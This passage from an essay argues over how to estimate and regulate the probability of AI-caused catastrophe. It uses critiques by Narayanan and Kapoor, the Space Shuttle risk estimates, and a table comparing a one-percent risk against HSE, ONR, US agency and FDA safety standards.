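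Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can calculate the chance that it is itself wrong, so any estimate adjusted for that chance becomes a guess. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to find accurate values, but argue that crude ones are enough to expose an overconfident estimate. Their method can't show that one percent is right. It raises a tiny probability only as far as there is some reason to think the risk would be substantial if the argument for that probability failed. There is no such reason for alien landings, but many researchers who have studied AI believe its risk is at least one percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that those beliefs lack evidence too.

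In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's best estimate of the chance of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI is about 1.6 percent, but he warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. A few very dangerous possibilities can pull up the average even if the risk is low in most possibilities.

Whether this matters depends on what the number is for. Suppose 99 of 100 identical-looking aircraft are safe, and the other has a fault that is certain to make it crash on its next flight. A typical aircraft has no risk, but a passenger who boards one at random has a one-percent chance of dying, so the average is the right number for that passenger. The typical case matters more to an engineer, who could find the faulty aircraft and let the others fly. Similarly, great uncertainty about AI is a reason to fund research that could reveal which possibility is real before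 anyone launches a superintelligence.

This also weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaints. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster torn evenly between 1 percent and one in a million does best to answer with the average, about 0.5 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such an answer inflated because it lies near the top of the range, but it is the correct probability for someone who has to decide whether to take the risk.

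### One in 100,000 on the Space Shuttle

NASA's managers once put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while the agency's working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have expected to lose only one shuttle in more than 270 years of daily launches. The physicist Richard Feynman described the disagreement in an appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of the shuttle *Challenger*.

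The shuttles flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011, and everyone on board died in two of them, the last flights of *Challenger* and *Columbia*. The chance of losing two or more shuttles would have been about one in 1.1 million if the managers' estimate had been right, and about 39 percent if the engineers' had been.

An outsider who trusted the managers could still have avoided most of their error. Suppose that before the first launch this person had given the managers a 90 percent chance of being right and the engineers a 10 percent chance. The combined estimate would have been

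0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or 1 in 1,000 per flight. That is 100 times the managers' estimate, even though the outsider thought the managers were probably right.

The engineers could study earlier rockets and test the shuttle's parts. AI forecasters lack that advantage, so the engineers' success is no evidence that a one-percent guess about extinction is accurate. People also remember the shuttle because the managers' low estimate failed so badly, and many other low estimates may have been sound. But the managers' organisation built and flew the shuttle, and they were still wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. An AI company's assurance that the risk is tiny would need much stronger evidence than the company's confidence in its own work.

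### How wrong would one percent have to be?

Even if nobody knows whether a one-percent estimate is accurate, safety standards can help show how much too high it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable under existing rules. The last column of the table below assumes that the risk by 2100 is either one percent or zero, and shows how sure someone would have to be that it is zero for the risk to be acceptable.

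| Standard | Total risk by 2100 that just meets it | One percent would have to be too high by a factor of | How sure someone must be that the risk is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE: upper limit for a member of the public | 0.74% | 1.4 | 26% |
| ONR: upper level for accidents with 100 or more deaths | 0.074% | 14 | 93% |
| US agencies: always acted above this when the whole population was exposed | 0.03% | 33 | 97% |
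| HSE: broadly acceptable for a member of the public | 0.0074% | 140 | 99.3% |
| FDA: insignificant cancer risk | 0.0001% | 10,000 | 99.99% |

*Annual limits are multiplied by 74 years.*

A small error would bring one percent within HSE's upper limit, so that comparison deserves little weight. An error by a factor of 14 is also plausible, since the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight. Comparisons with the stricter standards can withstand larger errors. If the AI experts' median of 3 percent were 100 times too high, the corrected figure would only then fall to the level above which American agencies always acted.

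The public's answers changed by a factor of 600,000, more than enough to reverse every comparison in the table, so a single estimate of one percent can't prove that AI fails any of these standards. But the weakness of the estimate doesn't show that AI meets the stricter ones either. To claim that, someone would need to be at least 97 percent sure that the risk is zero, and 99.99 percent sure for the FDA's standard.

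Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the last column assumes there is some reason to consider one percent. They would not count the number of forecasters who believe it as a reason, because people without evidence can all make the same mistake. Still, about a quarter of the superforecasters, the more sceptical group in the tournament, put the risk at one percent or more after months of argument. A regulator who gave those forecasters even one chance in 1,000 of being right would get a risk ten times the FDA's level.
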